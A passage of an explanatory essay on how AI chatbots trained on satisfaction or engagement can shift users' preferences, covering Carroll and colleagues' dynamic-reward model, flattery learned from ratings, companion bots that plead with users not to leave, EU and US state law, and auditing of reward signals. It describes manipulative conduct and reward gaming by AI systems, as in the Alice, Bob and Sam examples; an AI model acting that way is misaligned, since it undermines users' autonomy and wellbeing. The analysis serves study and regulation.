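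Users also can't tell from the labels whether OpenAI is keeping advertising out of its training. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. If it later rewarded ChatGPT for replies that led people to click on ads, the replies could become better at selling while the ads below them looked exactly as they do now.

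## When the influence changes the preferences that judge it

Someone may approve of an influence only because it changed what she wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

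If Alice changed her mind on her own, the assistant only has to decide which instruction to follow. But suppose it was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

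The earlier Alice and the later Alice both have some claim to decide. The earlier Alice set the goal before the assistant had influenced her. The later Alice has to live with the result, and people sometimes discover that an old goal was wrong for them. Whether Alice agrees to the influence therefore depends on when someone asks her.

### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe training with a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action a and the world moves from state s to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step, and the AI is trained to maximise the expected total score. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that people always want the same things.

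Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of mind of the user, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the user's state of mind to θ′, if the AI takes action a when they are s and θ.
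- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in state of mind θ would give to a step.

Because the AI's action affects θ′, the AI can change how the user will score later steps. A user can also score steps that happen when she is in a different state of mind, as the earlier Alice does when she is horrified to imagine her later self. A developer therefore has to choose which state of mind to use for the scores before adding them up, and the model doesn't specify which. The AI influences the user if her state of mind develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

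### A two-period example

Suppose Alice's assistant can either leave her preferences alone or change them. Without influence, her satisfaction is 5 in each of two periods. With influence, it is 2 in the first period, while she still has her old preferences, and 9 in the second, after they have changed. Both periods with influence would score 2 by her old preferences and 9 by her new ones.

| Which preferences supply the scores | Without influence | With influence |
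|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time (θ_t) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Those she started with (θ_0) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Those she ends up with (θ_H) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The same things happen to Alice in all three rows, but training on the first or third total would reward the assistant for influencing her, and training on the second would reward it for leaving her alone.

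The first and third rows also assume that a 9 from the new Alice means as much as a 9 from the old one, but she may just have become easier to please. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where this assumption gives a bad result. In her ordinary state, a user gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence puts her in a more generous state, in which she gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises her total satisfaction, as she scores it at each step, would therefore influence her, even though she prefers being left alone both before and after the influence.

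The old Alice shouldn't score the first period far below 2 just because she strongly opposes the influence. If she could lower her score to block it, the new Alice could raise hers to justify it, and the scores would no longer measure satisfaction.

### What common training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble objectives that reward influencing people's preferences or locking them in. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as those that choose videos, usually earn reward for each click or view. The user's preferences at that moment determine whether she clicks, so the total reward resembles the objective in the first row of the table.

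They illustrate the danger with the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first he rates such content −100 and being left alone 10, but once influenced he rates the content 100. Over three steps, showing him the content every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. Over two steps, showing it scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so influencing Bob gives the higher total only if training counts enough future steps.

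Chatbot training can resemble the third row. A rater compares replies after reading them, so a reply can affect the rater's judgement before the rater scores it. For a chatbot trained over whole conversations, a thumbs rating from the user on every reply would make the objective resemble satisfaction at the time, while a single rating at the end would make it resemble final satisfaction.

A developer could instead learn a user's preferences and then train the chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. This resembles the second row and can lock in those preferences. In the paper's example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, though he would have come to question them without it. Retraining it on his newer preferences may not help, because by then he may have told the developer that he wants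 to stay as he is.

These comparisons rest on strong assumptions, for example that the system can tell what state of mind a user is in. Real reward models mix the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to reward undesirable influence too, because nobody designed it to balance people's earlier and later preferences. But their argument is about which behaviour would score best, and their examples are small and constructed, so their work doesn't show how often real systems change what people want.

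### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight rules for what an AI should maximise when preferences can change. The last column applies each rule to the invented example, assuming Alice's preferences would have stayed the same without the assistant.

| Rule | What the AI maximises | Influence Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each period's score by her preferences at the time | Yes, 11 to 10 |
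| Final reward | All periods, scored by the preferences she ends up with | Yes, 18 to 10 |
| Initial reward | All periods, scored by the preferences she started with | No, 4 to 10 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each period's score by the preferences she would have had without the AI | No, 4 to 10 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how her preferences develop | No, the rule forbids it |
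| Myopic reward | The current period's score only | No, 2 to 5 |
| Privileged reward | All periods, scored by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Improvements on inaction by every set of preferences she could have | No, her old preferences object |

Real-time and final reward allow the AI to help people change, but they also allow too much influence. Final reward is the more dangerous of the two because it gives no weight to the user's initial objections once she has dropped them. Under final reward, the AI would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if it had only one step.

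An AI trained on initial reward respects what the user first asked for, but it can hold her to that after she has good reason to change her mind. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the AI, it would keep him one, pulling him back if he began to doubt. Natural shifts reward avoids some of this problem by following the changes he would have made without the AI. But a developer would have to know what those changes were, and the AI couldn't help Bob improve on them.

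Neither rule reliably prevents influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate being one. Under both rules, the assistant should still motivate him, because the scores come from his original ambition.

Constrained real-time reward rules out influence, but it also rules out much of what people want from an AI. A therapy chatbot can do little for a patient if it may not alter how the patient's thinking develops, and in most of the paper's examples this rule permits only inaction. Myopic reward stops the AI from planning ahead, which makes it less capable without making it safe. A myopic system is still rewarded for clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the user's disappointment comes later. YouTube explored longer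 planning partly to reduce clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead may learn how to make viewing habitual.

A system that chooses one item at a time can also end up behaving as if it had planned the whole session. This can happen if it picks whatever it predicts will keep the user longest and the company keeps retraining it on the results. A companion app could do the same if it selected each reply to prolong the conversation or bring the user back.

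Privileged reward works well if the developer chooses the right preferences, but choosing them is the original problem. One compromise, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to take a weighted average of what a person's different selves want, though the developer still has to choose the weights. For example, if Alice's new preferences would give each uninfluenced period a 1, the average favours influencing her whenever her old preferences get less than about 73% of the weight.

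ParetoUD is the paper's most cautious proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the AI's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user could come to have. "Pareto" adds the requirement that no other behaviour meeting this condition is better by some of those preferences and worse by none. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would rank staying undecided last now, and also after becoming a cook or a teacher, so the AI may encourage either career.

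Such agreement is rare. A single set of preferences can rule out an action, even if the user would hold those preferences only after some strange influence. ParetoUD would therefore often have the AI do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

### Why the scores can't settle it

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she rates being nudged 100 and wishes the AI would always nudge her, even when she is tired. Bob's ratings are the same, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

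No rule that uses only these scores can produce both results, because the scores are the same in both cases. A developer could write a separate rule for each case, but a general-purpose chatbot is used in far too many situations for that. The rule needs other information to distinguish Diana from Bob, such as whether each of them consented. If Diana asked for the nudges last week, knowing she would resent them when tired, the trainer has her permission, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs.

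### Education and friendship also change preferences

One objection is that nobody could follow a rule against changing what people want. Good teachers give pupils new interests, and friends pick up each other's tastes. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence is sometimes the purpose of a system, as with tutoring or therapy. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* likewise argues in its abstract that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

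The objection rules out a ban on all influence, but it doesn't justify the influence on Alice. An adult who joins a philosophy class expects it to change some of her views. She can examine the arguments, discuss them with other people and stop going. Alice, however, asked for help with eating well, and the assistant worked against that goal without telling her. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related point about shifts in people's moral judgements. A developer needs to know what caused a shift before deciding whether to follow it, since a considered change of mind deserves more weight than random variation.

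Teachers and friends also have reasons to please people, and some flatter. But a decent teacher wants the pupil to learn, and would not count it as success if the pupil stopped caring about the subject. Under a satisfaction score, the assistant gets the same credit for improving Alice's diet as for making her stop caring about it. Schools are also a poor model for consent, because children often have no choice about attending. Children's need for an education and the school's accountability to parents and the public justify teaching them, but a chatbot has no such authority over an adult who uses it.

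### A later answer to the paper

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply directly to Carroll and colleagues, arguing that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so developers should govern it instead of trying to remove it. They fairly object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. But they go too far in claiming that inaction always satisfies it, since in Taylor's case every set of preferences favours doing something.

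Kanwal and Tran would have an AI pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within several limits. Three of them bear directly on Alice:

- **Reflective endorsement.** Judged by the preferences she ends up with, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set level.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences may move only so far in total, and only so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. For a tutoring system, the baseline could be a human tutor.
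- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.

Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Alice, because she ends up satisfied. Final reward has the same weakness. Epistemic integrity would rule out soothing her with false claims about her health, but it would still allow the assistant to teach her to care less about risks she fully understood. Bounded influence might rule that out, if someone had set the limit low enough and could measure the change.

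Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits, the baselines or the methods of measurement, and they acknowledge that choosing them requires value judgements. A strict limit could block a change that someone badly needs, such as recovery from an addiction. Their proposal is more practical than requiring every possible self to agree, but they haven't tested it on people or on a trained model.

### Advance consent, repeated consent and later endorsement

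Advance consent best protects people from being changed in ways they would reject, because it relies on the preferences they have before the influence begins. Some people object beforehand. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% would not necessarily agree to it, so a company still has to ask.

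The weakness of advance consent is that it can lock users into an earlier choice. When Alice told her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, she might not have foreseen that her health would recover. An end date, one of Nora's precautions with the encouraging setting, would give Alice a chance to reconsider.

Alice can't know in advance exactly what it will be like to want different things. Some philosophers whom Carroll and colleagues discuss conclude that nobody can make such a choice rationally, because the choice changes the standards for judging it. Even if they are right, that would not invalidate her consent, just as the injection's unknown risk did not invalidate Miguel's. But she has to know that the influence may change what she wants, so agreeing to "personalised meal suggestions" would not be enough.

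A user can agree to a series of small changes that add up to one she would have refused. Asking her again at every stage seems to solve lock-in, because each answer reflects her current preferences, but it doesn't prevent this. Suppose Alice will always accept one more fast-food meal a month than she is used to. If the assistant asks every month, she goes from none to twelve meals a month within a year. She agreed to every step, but at the start she would have refused the whole change. A limit on the speed of change wouldn't stop this, but a limit on the total could. Showing her the original goal at each renewal could also stop it, if the assistant told her how far she had moved from that goal and what part it had played.

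Later endorsement is the weakest of the three, because the influence itself can produce it. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. As Carroll and colleagues report, Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can pass this test by changing what people want. He suggests that people should have to approve of the nudge both before and after it. The assistant's influence on Alice fails that stricter test, and so does the influence on Bob.

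Suppose the assistant could instead have made Alice love vegetables, and she would have been just as grateful for that. Her approval would then be especially uninformative, because it couldn't help us tell which influence was better for her. The same doubt applies to the e-book buyers who kept their books after the debriefing, since the chatbot may have helped make them like the books.

Her later judgement still matters for what happens next. If the new Alice knows what the assistant did and wants to go on eating fast food, that is now her choice, and forcing the old preferences back on her would be another influence without consent. But letting her keep her new preferences doesn't excuse the company for how she got them. Her regret would also be stronger evidence than her approval, because the influence tended to make her content. If she objects anyway, the company has strong evidence that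 something went wrong.

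## What the law forbids, requires and lets users agree to

Laws as of December 2026 depend on simple facts, such as whether Alice came to serious harm, whether anyone told her she was talking to a machine, and whether she is under 18. A regulator looking into her assistant wouldn't have to decide whether her old preferences or her new ones should count. Lawmakers have taken three approaches, in which consent plays only a small part: banning the most harmful manipulation, making companies disclose certain facts, and restricting how companion chatbots behave.

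### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to companies that use them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban don't bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to read it. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly because the fines are so high. A system breaks the ban only if it meets several conditions at once.

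The ban applies only to systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, as with an image shown too briefly to notice, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative", but the Commission takes it to mean techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so a guilt trip could qualify.

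The technique must also materially distort someone's behaviour, which means its effect must be substantial. Regulators normally consider the average member of the affected group, but they may consider particular individuals instead when the manipulation is tailored to them. That exception matters for a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, because its average user would show no distortion.

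The distortion must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. By that standard, Nora wouldn't be making an informed decision if she borrowed money because a chatbot praised her business plan and nobody had told her that its training favoured praise. The chatbot need not say anything false, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way.

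Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Most of the influence in the earlier experiments would not meet this condition, since ending up with a sponsored e-book, for instance, is not a significant harm. Nora's loan might meet it if she lost her savings.

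The Commission's examples include companion apps that fall under the ban and others that don't. An app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. An app can use a human-like design to be more appealing and increase engagement without falling under the ban, as long as it doesn't manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Selecting replies to prolong conversations, as Chai did, is therefore not illegal in itself.

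Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It doesn't require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. A regulator can therefore ban a companion app that exploits lonely adults only if the app meets every condition for a ban under Article 5(1)(a).

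### Influence that nobody intended

The ban covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended effects, but lawmakers widened it during drafting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The Commission applies this to training. A system may learn to manipulate people because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation is a way to "game" human feedback. Either case can fall under the ban, even if the developer did not intend it. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into excessive exercise without rest or water. If the company could expect some users to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and took no suitable precautions, the ban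 applies even though the company meant to make people healthier.

Behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from manipulation that a system has learned. Flattery that comes from training on thumbs-up ratings could be either. Nobody designs it, but the ratings reward it, so it looks more like gamed feedback than an accident.

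Much would depend on what the company could have foreseen and what it did about it. After OpenAI's public account of the April 2025 update, a developer that trains on users' ratings would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected flattery. With false claims too, the Commission generally excuses a chatbot's occasional fabrications if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, but it does not excuse deception that a system learns because deceiving improves its performance. A company that selected replies for persuasiveness, and saw accuracy fall as a result, would be closer to the second case.

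### What consent changes

Article 5 has no general exception for people who agree to be manipulated, but the recitals and the Commission's guidelines discuss consent. Under recital 29, the ban doesn't affect lawful medical treatment. The Commission's example is the use of subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation. The patient or a legal representative must explicitly consent, and the treatment must meet medical standards.

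The Commission's other example is an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language. The app isn't manipulative if the company is open about how it works and users can freely choose whether to use it. This resembles the authorised deception in placebo research, because the learner agrees to a method without being able to notice each use of it. In both examples, consent helps show that the influence respects the person's choice. Outside medicine, the Commission gives no example of consent excusing a technique likely to cause significant harm. Consent also means little if the user later can't resist the influence.

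A lack of consent also doesn't make an influence illegal under Article 5. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and worth the benefit, and the example doesn't depend on users having agreed to the techniques. Another example is security training that sends people fake phishing messages without their knowledge. In Gibert's view, influence like this could still infringe someone's rights, but this part of EU law deals with serious harm.

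EU consumer law covers some of the remaining cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's commercial decisions, even if they cause no significant harm. A bookshop with a secretly biased chatbot would be more likely to violate this directive than the AI Act. The directive wouldn't help someone whose political opinions a chatbot had changed, because no purchase was involved.

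### Consent to the use of data

When a company asks users for consent in a pop-up, it is usually asking to use their data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using someone's personal data, and consent is one of several. For example, a social network may need consent to personalise ads using what people do elsewhere online. The consent must be freely given and informed.

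Suppose Nora ticks a box that lets a company train its chatbot on her conversations and ratings. She has agreed to a use of her data, but not to being flattered by the resulting model, and she couldn't prevent the flattery by refusing. The company would have to leave her ratings out, but the chatbot would still flatter her because it learned to do so from other people's ratings. Withdrawing her consent later wouldn't by itself change how the model behaves either.

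The best-known penalty against a companion app has the same limit. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, gave users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective way of checking their age. These are serious failings, especially in an app that held intimate conversations with children. But Luka could have corrected all three without changing Replika's replies, and the authority did not rule on whether Replika manipulated anyone.

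### Notices

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. The Commission sees this as a way to reduce deception, but says a chatbot with the notice can still break the ban on manipulation. Article 50(1) doesn't require a company to reveal what it trained the chatbot to achieve, so it leaves out intent disclosure, the only kind of disclosure that made a real difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

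The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to intent disclosure. A political ad must be recognisable as one and name its sponsor. A targeted ad must also describe the targeting techniques, their main parameters and any use of AI. Targeting may use only personal data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to let the advertiser use for this purpose. Advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data, such as religion, or target anyone at least a year below voting age.

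However, this regulation covers advertising, not what chatbots write in ordinary conversations. If training gave a chatbot a slant on rent control and nobody had paid for it, there would be no ad to label and no sponsor to name. The regulation again requires consent to the use of data, and a voter who gives that consent to receive targeted ads has not agreed to have her opinions changed.

A Connecticut rule looks more like consent to the service itself. The state's 2026 law on AI, SB 5, requires companies that sell AI subscriptions to give customers written notice of the key terms and get their written acceptance. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), which describes the bill as the state Senate amended it, the notice must contain enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to subscribe. It must specifically cover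 limits on use and the company's right to reduce the service. A chatbot's training objective is not among the listed items, although one could argue that a reasonable consumer would want to know about it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have gone further than the EU in writing rules specifically for companion chatbots. The first two laws dealt mainly with suicide and users who forget they are talking to a machine. New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) took effect in November 2025, and California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service.

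Neither law limits what a company may train a chatbot to do, though an earlier version of SB 243 would have. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, that version required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging people to use them more. Trade groups including TechNet opposed it, and the final law has no such rule.

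Newer laws restrict engagement techniques, mainly for children. In October 2026 New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which bans twelve kinds of behaviour and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Connecticut's rules on AI companions take effect the same day.

| Law | Limits on engagement techniques | Notices and reminders |
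|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | None | An AI notice if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours |
| New York (2025) | None | A "not human" notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continuous use |
| New York (2026) | For minors and users of unchecked age: no flattery, emotional appeals, or pursuit of engagement that overrides safety guardrails | None added |
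| Connecticut, SB 5 (2026) | For minors: no excessive praise or simulated guilt or loneliness to extend a conversation | If a reasonable person could be misled, an AI notice: constant, or repeated hourly for minors and three-hourly for adults |

Connecticut's list closely resembles what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Companies must prevent chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. They must also prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents, or suggesting that a purchase is necessary to continue the relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Washington has a similar ban on manipulative techniques that extend engagement with minors.

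New York's 2026 law is broader because it covers nearly any chatbot that holds an open-ended conversation, including general assistants. A company must treat a user as it would a child unless it has checked that the user is an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them. The law voids any waiver of liability in a company's terms of service, so the protected users can't sign these protections away.

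California added to its own rules in September 2026. A new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions.

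Congress has passed no comparable law. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika, alleging that its maker, Luka, advertised it deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. Unlike the Italian fine, the complaint directly concerns influence, but its claims are unproven and the agency doesn't have to act on them. States can also use general consumer protection law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

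China has the widest approach. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and Just Security describes them as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly. Just Security also urges the United States to treat emotional dependency as a risk for users of every age, not only children. The earlier Chinese draft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed, required companies to assess users' dependence and intervene in cases of addiction. It also prohibited emotional companionship services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. One drawback of the draft was that companies would have to study users' emotions closely to assess their dependence.

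### Do these rules burden useful tools?

Critics argue that the new state laws cover far more than manipulative companions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggested that Connecticut's might be the most restrictive in the country. According to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, the firm warned that the law could amount to a ban on general-purpose chatbots for under-18s, because developers can't make a language model reliably avoid everything the law lists.

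New York's law strengthens this criticism. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general chatbot that she has dyslexia and asks for help with an essay. The next day, the chatbot may not use what she told it, because the law bars it from using health or personal information from an earlier session. It also may not give its "personal opinion" on which of two openings works better. The law exempts some research and technical tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else. Adults who want these ordinary features will have to let the company check their age.

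The wording is also vague. Levy quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The ban on "flattery or sycophancy" is an example, since even the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed about what sycophancy is. A company that fears a $25,000 penalty might train its chatbot to be cold to a child who needs encouragement.

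The laws require less than the critics suggest. Connecticut requires companies to take measures that meet or exceed industry standards, not to guarantee that a chatbot never misbehaves. The state also exempts many customer service bots, narrow school tools and health care systems. New York's limit on memory has some justification too, since stored notes can help a chatbot pick out users it can exploit, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. But that chatbot could also pick them out without the notes, so the limit would remove a useful feature and only part of the danger.

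Lawmakers would do better to ban specific conduct. A homework chatbot can follow a rule against pleading with a child who says goodbye without becoming less useful, because helping with homework doesn't require pleading. A ban on flattery or opinions is much harder to follow without making the chatbot less useful.

Critics also say that lawmakers are copying measures that did little to curb social media, such as prompts to take a break, which leave the product as hard to put down as before. The objection is fair for the three-hour reminders, because the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested worked within minutes, long before a reminder would appear. A pause might still help a user decide whether to go on during a very long session. The newer laws address the criticism more fully, because they restrict what the chatbot does instead of just interrupting it.

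### A chatbot that discourages people from leaving

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot on whether users return the next day. The chatbot learns to answer "goodnight" by claiming that it will be lonely, though nobody told it to. The company notices this in testing and releases the chatbot anyway. Two of its users are Sam, a lonely man of 34, and Ella, who is 15.

Under the EU's ban, the chatbot's claim to be lonely could count as a deceptive technique, because it gives Sam a false reason to stay. The company knew about this behaviour and did nothing, so it can't easily call it incidental. The company has not broken the ban if Sam just loses twenty minutes of sleep now and then, but it may have if he becomes so dependent on the chatbot that he stops seeing friends and grows depressed. A regulator would still need to show a plausible link between the pleading and his depression, which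 is difficult if he also lost his job that year.

In Ella's case, the regulator could use the provision on vulnerabilities due to age. It would still have to show significant harm, but harm that is minor for an adult may be significant for a child. The Commission's examples include human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long children use them.

Suppose Sam had instead chosen a "clingy" character after reading that it would try to keep him talking, and he could switch this behaviour off at any time. This would be good evidence that he had agreed to a kind of role-play. But the ban could still apply if he later found himself unable to leave, because it includes techniques that people recognise but can't resist.

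The notice rules would hardly affect this company. It can comply with Article 50(1) by telling Sam and Ella that they are talking to an AI, without mentioning that it trained the chatbot to bring them back. If Sam let the company use his conversations for training, that did not mean he agreed to let the chatbot plead with him. Consumer law might help him if the chatbot pressed him to keep a paid subscription.

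In the United States, the rules depend on the state, the date and the user's age. In December 2026, California entitles Ella to a reminder every three hours if the company knows she is a minor, and New York entitles both Ella and Sam to be told every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Neither state's companion law forbids the pleading. From January 2027, New York will forbid the chatbot from pleading with Ella, and with Sam until the company has checked his age. Connecticut will forbid it from pleading with Ella if the company knows or has reason to believe she is a minor, but its ban won't cover Sam.

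In Connecticut, where the rule covers manipulative techniques "intended to extend the interaction", the company could also argue that nobody intended the chatbot to plead. This argument is weak if the company trained the chatbot to bring users back and released it knowing how it did so. It would be stronger if the company trained only on thumbs-up ratings and never checked what happened when users said goodbye. New York's law avoids the problem by listing what the chatbot may not write, whatever the company intended.

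Even where the law protects Ella, the company may keep training the chatbot for return visits if it removes the prohibited behaviour. The chatbot might then learn another way to keep her coming back that isn't on the list of prohibited behaviours. Once the company has confirmed that Sam is an adult, both states allow the chatbot to keep pleading with him, and neither requires the company to ask whether he wants that.

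## How outsiders could check for trained influence

Before a regulator can enforce a ban on pleading with Ella, it has to find out that the chatbot pleads. Ella may never complain, and the company has little reason to disclose it. Outsiders could look for trained influence at four points, and they would see something different at each.

| What to inspect | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who can see it in December 2026 |
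|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weights | Which reactions training rewards | What the model learned to do to get them | The company; EU regulators can request some documentation |
| The model before release | How it treats test users, and whether they change their minds | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger | The company and any testers it invites |
| Conversations after release | How it treats real users, including small groups | Which part of training caused the behaviour | The company; each user sees only their own |
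| One conversation, with warnings added | Tactics, at the moment the user meets them | How the chatbot treats other people | The user, but only if a reliable tool exists |

### Reading the reward signals

A list of reward signals helps auditors decide what to test. If a company rewards replies that keep people talking, auditors should check how the chatbot responds when users say goodbye. If the company rewards replies that get a thumbs-up, they should give the chatbot weak business plans and see whether it praises them.

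Auditors could learn more by using the reward model. They could write two replies to the same goodbye, one that accepts it and one that pleads with the user to stay, and see which scores higher. Shapira and colleagues did something similar with factual mistakes and publicly available reward models. If auditors also knew how much weight each training signal carried, they could work out whether the other signals outweigh a preference for pleading. None of these checks would expose a user to the chatbot.

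But a company can know its objective and still not foresee the result. ChatGPT's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins far more often after GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Further training spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

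Nobody would have predicted from the description "we reward a nerdy style" that a model would start mentioning goblins. Records of the reward signals still let OpenAI find the cause once people had noticed the effect. The best evidence would come from training two versions of a model, one with a signal and one without, and comparing how they treat users. Outsiders rarely have the data or computing power to do this, so an auditor would need the right to make the company run the comparison.

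EU regulators can ask for part of this information. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Users and independent researchers have no right to request it. A company whose companion app uses its own reward model to pick replies from another company's chatbot may not count as the developer of a general-purpose model, in which case these requirements would not apply to it.

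### Looking for mechanisms of influence

Testers also need to know what manipulation looks like. El-Sayed and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers look for the mechanisms of influence as well as harmful results, because results depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They grouped the mechanisms into six types and ranked them by how likely each is to undermine someone's reasoning:

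- **Higher risk:** deception, and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, threats and social pressure.
- **Intermediate risk:** seeming human, building trust and rapport, and changing how choices appear.
- **Lower risk:** personalisation.

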